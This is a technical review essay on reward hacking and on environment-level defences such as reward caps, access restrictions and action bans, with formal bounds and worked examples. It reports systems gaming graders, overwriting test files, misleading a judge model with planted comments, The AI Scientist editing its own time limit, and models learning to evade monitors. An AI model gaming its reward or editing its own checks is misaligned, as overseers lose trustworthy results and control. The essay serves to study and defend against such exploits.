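# Environment-level constraints against reward exploitation

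## How reward scores are exploited and where a defence can act

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers may also use scores to choose the best of a hundred answers from a language model, or rewrite a prompt until the score goes up. The score always stands in for something that the developer wants and usually cannot measure directly, such as a program that works. When the score does not match what the developer wants, a system can raise its score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several related terms, including reward gaming and reward tampering.

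Environment-level constraints are one type of defence that changes the task rather than the system. They are limits that the task environment enforces regardless of what the system has learned or been instructed to do, such as a cap on points or a test file that the system cannot open. It is unclear whether such limits remove exploits more reliably than the alternatives, and how much they can achieve when nobody knows how to specify the objective.

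### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other players, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would be a good enough measure of racing performance and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

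The boat's *policy* is the rule, learned or fixed, that it uses to choose actions. The *intended objective*, or true reward, is finishing the race. The *proxy reward* is the points, and the *grader* is the code that counts them. Circling in the lagoon is the *reward exploit*, behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the intended objective.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, puts this into symbols. For a task $x$ and an output $y$, let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward and $\hat{R}(x,y)$ the proxy. A policy $\pi$ then has an average true reward $J(\pi)$ and an average proxy reward $\hat{J}(\pi)$. Write $\Delta J$ and $\Delta\hat{J}$ for the changes in these two averages from one step of optimisation to the next. The characteristic sign of trouble is a score that rises while real performance falls:

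$$\Delta\hat{J} > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \Delta J < 0.$$

Wahi does not offer this as a full definition, because an exploit can exist before optimisation starts, or can raise the proxy while real performance stays flat. In one example of the latter, a prompt change raised the pass rate awarded by a judging model from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but precision at finding defects did not change. A proxy can also be inaccurate without doing harm. If it overstates every result by the same constant, it still ranks them correctly, so optimising it is safe.

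Researchers cannot observe $R$ directly, so they approximate it with independent tests or expert review. A study's *exploit rate* is the share of runs with at least one recorded exploit, and it depends on how that study defines an exploit.

### Four places to act

The developers of the boat agent could have changed the environment so that each target gives points only once. Suppose that a target is worth $v$ points and a lap of the lagoon, which hits three targets, takes $\tau$ seconds. Without the change, circling for $T$ seconds earns about $3vT/\tau$, which grows for as long as the race runs. With it, the lagoon yields $3v$ however long the boat stays there, and no policy can earn more than $Nv$ on a course with $N$ targets. This limit holds even if nobody foresaw that the boat could circle the lagoon. But the change doesn't reward finishing the race, so a boat that collected every target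 and stopped short of the finishing line would still have the top score.

They could also have shaped the reward, which means adding to it or transforming it to steer learning, for example with a bonus for distance covered or a penalty for going the wrong way. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets themselves as a shaping reward, given in small amounts on the way to the finish, that changed which policy was best. Shaping can do this unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, say the distance covered along the course, and adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on the route taken. Without discounting,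 a boat that returns to its starting point therefore gains nothing from the shaping. Other bonuses and penalties don't have this guarantee, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

Unlike the boat agent, language models can follow instructions. In the *Countdown-Code* test environment (2026), a model solves arithmetic puzzles and can also overwrite the file that checks its answers. One prompt reads "Do not modify the test.py file or change the verify_solution function", and a stricter version puts MUST NOT in capitals. The model can still write to the file under either wording. Wahi makes the converse point about permissions, that it is wrong to describe a change as a short edit to the text if it gives a system access to files and so exposes an answer key.

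Finally, developers can look for the exploit afterwards, which is called *post-hoc detection*. A person watches replays, or a script searches the logs for boats that keep hitting the same target, and the developers then reject or penalise those runs. In 2016, OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on the agent's episodes, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. All three aim to improve the training signal without changing the lagoon.

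### Three kinds of constraint

*Hardening* an environment means changing it so that known or suspected exploits no longer work. Engineers use three kinds of limits to do this.

A *reward bound*, or cap, limits the value that the reward can take. Car insurers, for example, pay no more than the car was worth, so an owner can't profit by wrecking it. The designer can choose the bound or derive it from a physical or logical limit, such as the shortest time in which given hardware could perform a computation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists capping among the possible defences, with two reservations. A cap can stop a strategy that has a small chance of a very large reward, but it cannot stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, because that trick earns only the normal full score. The designer may also need to cap the total reward,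 because a cap on the reward per timestep may miss the problem. In the boat race, each hit in the lagoon earned the normal reward, and only the total was abnormally high.

An *access restriction* limits what the system can read or change. For example, a developer may keep some tests hidden from a coding model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes a case in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The writing model began adding comments that described simple scripts as requiring tree traversal or string manipulation, and the labelling model repeated those claims. The researchers then removed the comments before passing on the code, so the labelling model had to base its labels on the code itself.

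Restricting write access matters as much. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to its own evaluator to study hacking. Its main proposal is to intervene in the model's internal representations, but it acknowledges that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler. Other limits also depend on permissions, because a system can loosen any limit it can edit. Dharna and colleagues recount how The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own experiments, hit a two-hour time limit and edited the code to allow four hours.

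The remaining kind limits which actions or results are admissible, as football's offside rule does when it disallows a goal. Dharna and colleagues report that a team training a plasma controller for a fusion reactor needed such a limit. The controller kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This caused heavy mechanical strain, and the physicists asked the team never to do it again. The team removed those coils from the available actions and retrained, and the new controller managed without them. Limits can also apply to results. A program-search system at Google DeepMind sometimes returned complex numbers to a grader designed for real numbers, and a check on the output type would rule out such answers.

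### Flawed rewards and missing constraints

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, so the agent follows the scoring rules but misses their purpose, as the boat did. The usual repair is to revise what earns reward. In the second, the environment is insufficiently constrained. The reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or an omission lets the agent bypass the challenge. The repair is to fix the bug or enforce a constraint that the designers had left implicit.

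Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between environment weaknesses and reward exploits fuzzy, because rewards and constraints together specify a task. Agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II found that if they left the area where the simulator let them control their units, the game's built-in AI took over and fought rather well, which raised their reward. The developers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a weakness of the environment. They add that if the developers had penalised the agents for the handover, the same behaviour would count as an exploit of the reward. In a game of hide-and-seek on an endless field, the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area, so the case fits both categories.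 The boat race is also hard to classify, because the same scoring rule would probably not have produced the circling without the lagoon or with the targets in other places.

If the category depends on the repair, then comparing different repairs to the same fault can settle which defence is better, but sorting exploits cannot. The term "environment-level exploitation", which Wang and colleagues use for rewriting tests or tampering with logs, needs similar caution because it describes where the exploit acts. Environment-level constraints also work against other kinds of exploit. For example, removing the misleading comments from the puzzles stopped the manipulation of a judge.

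### One rule, two uses

The rule that each target scores only once can either prevent an exploit or detect it. When the scoring code enforces the rule, a second hit earns nothing, so circling brings no gain for the policy to learn from and nobody has to notice it. The rule can also be applied after the fact, by a script that lists every boat that hit a target twice in a finished race, but then the points stand until someone acts on the list. Physical floors can be used in both ways too, since a grader can refuse credit for an impossibly short running time or mark the run for inspection.

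When a rule is wrong, a reviewer can let a flagged honest run stand, whereas a limit inside the score silently penalises every honest run it catches. How well flagging works depends on who reads the flags, how soon they read them, and whether training has already used the score. Amodei and colleagues describe a detection-only method called trip wires, in which developers plant a weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and stop the agent if it exploits the weakness. Amodei and colleagues expect trip wires to help diagnose the problem, not solve it, and note that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap.

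An automatic penalty is hard to classify. If a monitoring model lowers the score of suspicious runs during training, the penalty becomes part of the reward. It still belongs with detection because it affects only the exploits that the monitor recognises, whereas a counter that allows a reward only once works without recognising exploits.

### What "more reliable" could mean

The claim that one defence is more reliable than another can mean four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

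*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents that use tools on multi-step tasks, reports that hardening the environment reduced exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to about 0.8%.

A defence should also preserve reward for honest success, since blocking all reward would remove every exploit too. The benchmark's hardening caused no measured loss of correctness. Bounds are especially risky because the designer may be wrong about what is possible. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that the physicist Mario Krenn used to search for quantum-optics experiments that produce complex entanglement. Krenn thought nine dimensions was the absolute upper limit with the components he had allowed, but the program found a valid ten-dimensional state using a technique from the early 1990s that he did not know.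 A grader that rejected everything above nine dimensions would have rejected this valid result.

An environment can contain exploits that no agent has found yet. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. An agent reached an unprecedented 40% success rate by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold. This causes hallucinations in which monsters change their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the reward function registered success. Earlier algorithms had never found this exploit. Dharna and colleagues conclude that no one should assume an environment is free of reward hacks. Constraints differ a good deal in how well they prevent undiscovered exploits. A wall across the lagoon would stop one loop, while the pay-once rule stops every loop round any target on the course, including those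 that no agent has yet found.

The last test is continued optimisation. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains an exploit and that the grader scores it above any honest answer. If the developer draws $n$ answers and keeps the best-scoring one, that answer is an exploit with probability $1-(1-0.001)^n$, which is about 63% for $n = 1000$. This selection does not move the policy very far. The usual measure of such movement is the *KL divergence*, which compares two policies' output distributions, and Wahi cites a proof that keeping the best of $n$ gives a divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand draws. A low exploit rate in a finished model is therefore weak evidence of how often exploits would appear after further selection or training against the same grader.

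*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that monitor-based interventions during training can suppress hacking but also risk teaching the model to evade the monitor. If a rule grants each reward only once, a policy cannot get around it by disguising its behaviour, as long as the policy cannot access the counter. But training can still produce an exploit that earns reward within the rule.

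## What can be proved about capping a reward

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote only three sentences about capping, saying that it may be an effective solution "in some cases". Later mathematical work lets us specify those cases.

A cap was expected to stop rare strategies with extreme rewards. Suppose an honest run earns 1 point, while a glitch earns 10,000 points once in a thousand attempts and nothing otherwise. Attempting the glitch earns 10 points on average, so an optimiser will prefer it to honest work. With a cap of 1 point per run, attempting the glitch earns only 0.001 points on average, so the optimiser will prefer honest work.

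Such a cap does not stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes, because a cap limits only the size of a score and can't distinguish between two strategies with equal scores.

A cap on total reward is stricter than a cap per timestep but harder to set. A cap of 1 point per timestep still allows 10,000 points over 10,000 timesteps. A cap of 100 points on the whole run would stop the gain after 100 timesteps at that rate, but the designer has to know roughly how much a run can earn without exploiting the reward to set it.

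### A bound on the gap between proxy and true reward

Wahi derives a limit on how far optimisation can drive the proxy and the true reward apart. Write $e(x,y) = \hat{R}(x,y) - R(x,y)$ for the proxy's error on one output, and $g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ for a policy's average error. Suppose that every error lies in an interval of width $M$, and let $d$ be the KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$, averaged over tasks. Then

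$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

The change in average error is the sum, over all outputs, of each error times the change in that output's probability. The probability changes add up to zero, so subtracting the midpoint of the interval from every error leaves the sum the same, and each error then has absolute value at most $M/2$. The change in average error is therefore at most $M$ times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$.

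If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, each error lies between −1 and 1, so $M$ is at most 2. For a policy that has barely moved, with $d = 0.02$, the gap can change by at most $2\sqrt{0.01} = 0.2$, which is a useful guarantee. But keeping the best of 16 answers allows a divergence of up to $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.84$, which raises the bound to about 1.92. This is almost no guarantee, because the gap always lies between −1 and 1 and so can never change by more than 2.

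Part of the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds the total variation distance of best-of-$n$ selection directly. For 16 draws the distance is at most about 0.78, which lowers the limit from 1.92 to 1.56, but that is still too weak to be of much use.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so the error need not rise when a policy moves far from the start. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the proxy wrongly gives 1 point to the second. One policy moves away from the second output, reaching a divergence of about 0.28, and the proxy becomes more accurate. Another moves towards the second output, reaching a divergence of only 0.013, and the proxy's average error rises from 0.33 to 0.40. With $M = 1$, the bound on that rise is 0.08, so it can be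 fairly tight at short distances.

Capping the proxy alone does not make $M$ finite if the true reward is unbounded, because $M$ measures the difference between the two. With a cap per timestep, the bound grows with the length of the run. If both rewards are between 0 and 1 at each of $T$ steps, the error on the total can span an interval of width $2T$.

### Five outputs and two faulty proxies

To show how the location of an error matters, Wahi works through a model with only five possible outputs.

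| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The best output is c. Proxy A scores it reasonably but gives even higher scores to d and e, two poor outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. Proxy B's large error is on output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the starting policy produces. Neither proxy gives a score above 1. The starting policy's average true reward is 0.3085.

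To calculate what best-of-$n$ selection returns, rank the outputs by proxy score and let $F_i$ be the starting probability of drawing output $i$ or anything ranked below it. All $n$ draws rank no higher than $i$ with probability $F_i^n$, so selection returns $i$ with probability

$$q_n(i) = F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n, \qquad F_0 = 0.$$

Under proxy A, true reward first rises to about 0.68 at eight draws, because selection mostly finds c. With more draws, the rare outputs appear more often, and they are selected whenever they appear. After 100 draws, true reward is about 0.29, which is below its starting level, and it tends to 0.10, the true reward of e. So selecting on a proxy that never exceeds 1 can still reduce true reward well below where it started.

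Other optimisation methods fail similarly. Wahi also calculates the policy that maximises proxy A under a KL penalty. As the penalty weakens, true reward peaks at about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty in the calculation.

Under proxy B, true reward falls from the start. Two draws cut it from 0.31 to 0.18, and with more draws it tends to zero. Wahi also tries a restricted family of policies as a stand-in for prompt editing. Under proxy A, the restriction helps because the family can't concentrate on e, and true reward ends at about 0.60. Under proxy B, true reward ends at about 0.04 with the same family, because the exploit is close enough to the starting policy for even a restricted search to reach it.

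### Lowering the cap

Wahi doesn't lower the cap on either proxy, so the results below for lower caps are this report's own calculations from Wahi's published numbers.

Suppose that the grader counts any score above 0.80 as 0.80. Under proxy A, outputs c, d and e now tie for first place. Best-of-$n$ selection breaks ties at random, so it returns these three in the same proportions in which the starting policy produces them. The same holds for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, which is

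$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat{R}(y)/\lambda}.$$

Two outputs with equal scores get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Very strong optimisation therefore ends at the starting policy restricted to the outputs tied for the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for optimisation under a limit on a different divergence.

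Under proxy A the tied outputs have starting probabilities of 0.160, 0.035 and 0.005, which add up to 0.2. Their shares after strong optimisation are 80%, 17.5% and 2.5%, so true reward tends to

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.175 \times 0.40 + 0.025 \times 0.10 \approx 0.79.$$

Under proxy B, the same cap makes a and c tie. Their starting probabilities are 0.500 and 0.160, so a ends up with about 76% of the probability and true reward tends to $0.24 \times 0.90 \approx 0.22$. This is above zero but below the system's true reward of 0.31 before any optimisation.

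| Draws | A, original | A, capped at 0.80 | B, original | B, capped at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

*Average true reward under best-of-n selection.*

The effect of a cap depends on its level. With proxy A, true reward tends to 0.79 for any cap above 0.45 and up to 0.80. A cap of 0.90 leaves d and e tied above c, and true reward tends to only 0.36. A cap of 0.40 is too low, because b joins the tie and the limit falls to 0.62. The designer therefore needs to know roughly what the best honest work scores. No such level exists for proxy B. Lower caps bring more outputs into the tie until true reward is back at about 0.31, where it started.

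Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general formula that explains the difference. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the change in true reward equals a covariance under the starting policy:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_0) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(R,\; \frac{e^{\hat{R}/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\hat{R}/\lambda}]}\right).$$

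The fraction is the factor by which optimisation multiplies an output's probability. Optimisation helps if the outputs whose probabilities it multiplies most tend to be the better ones, weighting each output by its starting probability. When strong optimisation reaches a cap, the test is whether the tied outputs have a higher average true reward, under the starting policy, than all outputs together. With the cap at 0.80, the tied outputs average 0.79 under proxy A and 0.22 under proxy B, against 0.31 for all outputs.

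So a cap helps when exploits score above honest work and are rare at the start. In the earlier example, one in a thousand of the model's answers is an exploit, and picking the highest-scoring of a thousand answers returns an exploit about 63% of the time. If half of the model's answers are correct and a cap makes exploits tie with them, this rate falls to about 0.2%.

### When training breaks the tie

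This arithmetic assumes that tied outputs keep their starting proportions. Best-of-$n$ selection guarantees that, but training a neural network doesn't.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with a verifier that scores each answer 0 or 1. This amounts to a very tight cap, since a correct answer and a successful exploit both earn 1. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer, and they model training as smooth gradient ascent on the average reward.

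Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are exploits. Each group of answers has a gradient, the direction in parameter space that most increases the group's log-probability. Let $u$ be the gradient for correct answers minus the gradient for rejected ones, and let $v$ be the gradient for exploits minus the gradient for correct answers. Moya and colleagues show that the share of exploits grows exactly when

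$$u \cdot v + q\,|v|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. The second is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, because exploits contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are.

The simplest case is a policy with one exploit, one correct answer and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. The first term then equals −1 and the second equals $2q$, so the exploit's share grows only if it already makes up more than half of the accepted answers. But in a language model, all answers share the same parameters, and the first term can be positive. For example, a coding model might learn early on to match the example outputs in the task description. This makes correct programs more likely, but it may do more to raise the probability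 of programs that just print the expected outputs. An exploit can then spread from a very low starting share, although its reward is never higher than that of a correct answer.

True performance falls when the loss from this shift exceeds the gain from rising acceptance, or $p\dot{q} > (1-q)\dot{p}$, where dots mark rates of change. Whether this condition holds can change during training.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the verifier's output can reliably fix this. If the correct answers and the exploits that the verifier accepts swapped places, it would return the same scores and training would run the same way, so a correction that reduces exploits in one case would reduce correct answers in the other. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the verifier's scores, so it can't guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers either. A guarantee requires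 new information about correctness, which Moya and colleagues get by auditing some of the accepted answers.

### When errors have no upper limit

Removing the cap leads to a different problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. Mroueh notes that most reward models have no upper limit on their scores, because their final layer can output any number. Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original model, because they expect the reward model to be accurate in that range.

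*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail. The proxy reward is written as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

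The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Outputs above the threshold score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average. As $t$ rises, the policy produces these outputs less often, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

If the starting policy's error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x$ of at least 1, then errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces such errors once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average error about 15 higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount at a divergence of about 0.0003. Both policies behave normally almost all the time, so their true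 reward hardly changes, but their proxy reward is far higher.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has light tails, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward. For example, if the error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, producing errors above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs requires a KL divergence of about 10.

A cap on each output's score removes the problem. If no score can exceed 1, an output that the policy produces one time in a thousand can add no more than 0.001 to the average. The cap has to apply to each output before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider the alternative of averaging the raw scores and then squashing the average into a fixed range. A policy with rare, enormous errors can push that average close to its maximum while barely increasing the KL divergence. The only remaining way to improve the objective is then to lower the KL divergence,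 so the best policies end up no better than the starting one.

The cap must also be low. A model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum even without an added cap. If that maximum is in the thousands, then so is $M$ in Wahi's bound, and the bound is useless.

### What the heavy-tail result depends on

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence will both grow, which may let true reward grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as some systems do. A policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, without increasing the divergence, if it exploits slightly less often or lowers the quality of its other answers. Once the average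 score is large, lowering quality sacrifices less of the score than exploiting less often.

They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They gave Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found little to exploit. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would produce a KL divergence of more than 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests covered only two fairly small reward models, and the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

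Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the proxy's error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no maximum. The independence assumption is doubtful, and without it light tails do not guarantee a good result. In one counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy makes errors only on outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but have a larger spread than the true reward. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from errors on these outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true reward as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the highest scores favour outputs with a true reward near 1, but in either case true reward stops improving. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains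 why true performance fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments with learned reward models.

Other work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, also focuses on tails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives a case in which a heavy-tailed error drives the expected value of the goal to zero.

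Capping is not the only remedy for heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues keep the unlimited reward but replace the KL limit with one on the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

which penalises large increases in the probability of any output much more heavily. In the example above, the policy that produces errors above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs has a KL divergence of 0.02 but a Rényi divergence of about 14 for $\alpha = 2$. Raising the threshold to a million increases the latter to about 18, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme no longer makes it cheap. Zhang and colleagues prove a finite limit on the reward gain for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like the one in this example. Their method limits how far the policy moves and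 leaves the scores alone, so an exploit that scores highest before the change still scores highest after it.

Capping a reward changes the scores, which can itself be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares and whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and if the designer squeezes the reward into a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. They see less risk when the score was never the real objective, as in research on Atari games, where it is common to clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

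## What can be proved about limiting what an agent can do

Access restrictions and bans on actions remove some of an agent's strategies, whereas a cap only changes the reward that strategies earn. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked for which sets of policies a faulty proxy can be safe to optimise.

### Unhackable proxies

Take a set of policies, a true reward with average $J$ and a proxy with average $\hat{J}$. The two rewards are *hackable* on that set if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

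$$\hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi) \quad \text{while} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and no switch between policies that raises the proxy can lower the true reward. This guarantee would hold however far optimisation went, whereas Wahi's bound on proxy error weakens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little interest: those with a *trivial* reward, which gives every policy the same average, and those with *equivalent* rewards, which rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues looked for unhackable pairs of any other kind.

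In one example, a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, so it has eight possible policies. The true reward is 1 point per clean room. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. To raise the proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of those two rooms, so the true reward can't fall even if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen.

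The two-room proxy stops being unhackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy can differ from the true reward only through ties, such as the one between cleaning the kitchen and doing nothing. Randomisation allows a policy to score just above such a tie on the proxy while being worse than one of the tied policies under the true reward.

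Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general argument that applies when an agent may choose its policy at random at the start of a run. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. If the agent follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise, both expected rewards rise from their minimum to their maximum as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. Any policy $\pi$ therefore has the same proxy reward as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$, and the same true reward as the mixture at some $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than $\pi$ under one reward and lower under the other. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

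A policy that depends only on the current state can't depend on an earlier coin toss, so the proof for such policies instead uses their *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Average reward is linear in these counts. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial, unhackable rewards are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state, plus all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Both the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best score and the set of policies that pick one action at least 99% of the time in every state meet this condition. Excluding low-scoring or very random policies therefore doesn't make non-trivial rewards unhackable if they aren't equivalent.

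For any true reward and a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues construct an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They gradually change the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Any two policies must tie before they can swap places, and the reward at the first tie is the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, all the policies tie at the first tie, which makes the proxy trivial. Two points always lie on a line, so the guarantee needs at least three policies.

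### What a restriction can achieve

The result for finite sets guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but the designer's own proxy may not be one. For example, the attic-only proxy is hackable even when the set contains only eight policies. The construction also starts from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down.

Restricting the robot's options can still make the attic-only proxy unhackable. The only reversed pair among the eight policies is cleaning the attic alone and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, so removing either policy is enough. If the robot can no longer clean the attic alone, every policy with the top proxy score cleans at least two rooms. If the designer instead prevents it from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen without the attic, the proxy is also unhackable, but a robot that cleans only the attic still gets the top score and leaves two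 rooms dirty. Unhackability depends only on the policies that remain available, so a restriction can achieve it by removing the better policy in a reversed pair.

An agent that chooses at random, such as a language model that samples its answers, can still use any mixture of the remaining actions after one is banned. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about how the environment responds to actions, so their theorem also applies to the restricted environment, as long as the agent still has a choice of actions. A ban can eliminate every reversal only if the two rewards rank all the remaining policies identically or one of the rewards becomes trivial.

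This is a demanding standard, because any reversal counts, however small or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but the agent is very unlikely to learn to do that. With the two-room proxy, any robot that reaches the maximum score cleans at least two of the three rooms, even if it randomises. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as clearly too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only two policies, the trained one and a reference. Unhackable then means only that the trained policy can't beat the reference on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward.

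Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking requires limiting the set of possible policies or limiting optimisation, unless developers stop optimising rewards. It is harder to verify that limiting the set works if the designer tests the policies in a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition of reward hacking to two versions of an environment's dynamics, with the reward held fixed. The conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward on a finite set of policies do not guarantee that the simulator is unhackable, so it may rank even a short list of policies differently from the real environment.

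### What shaping leaves in place

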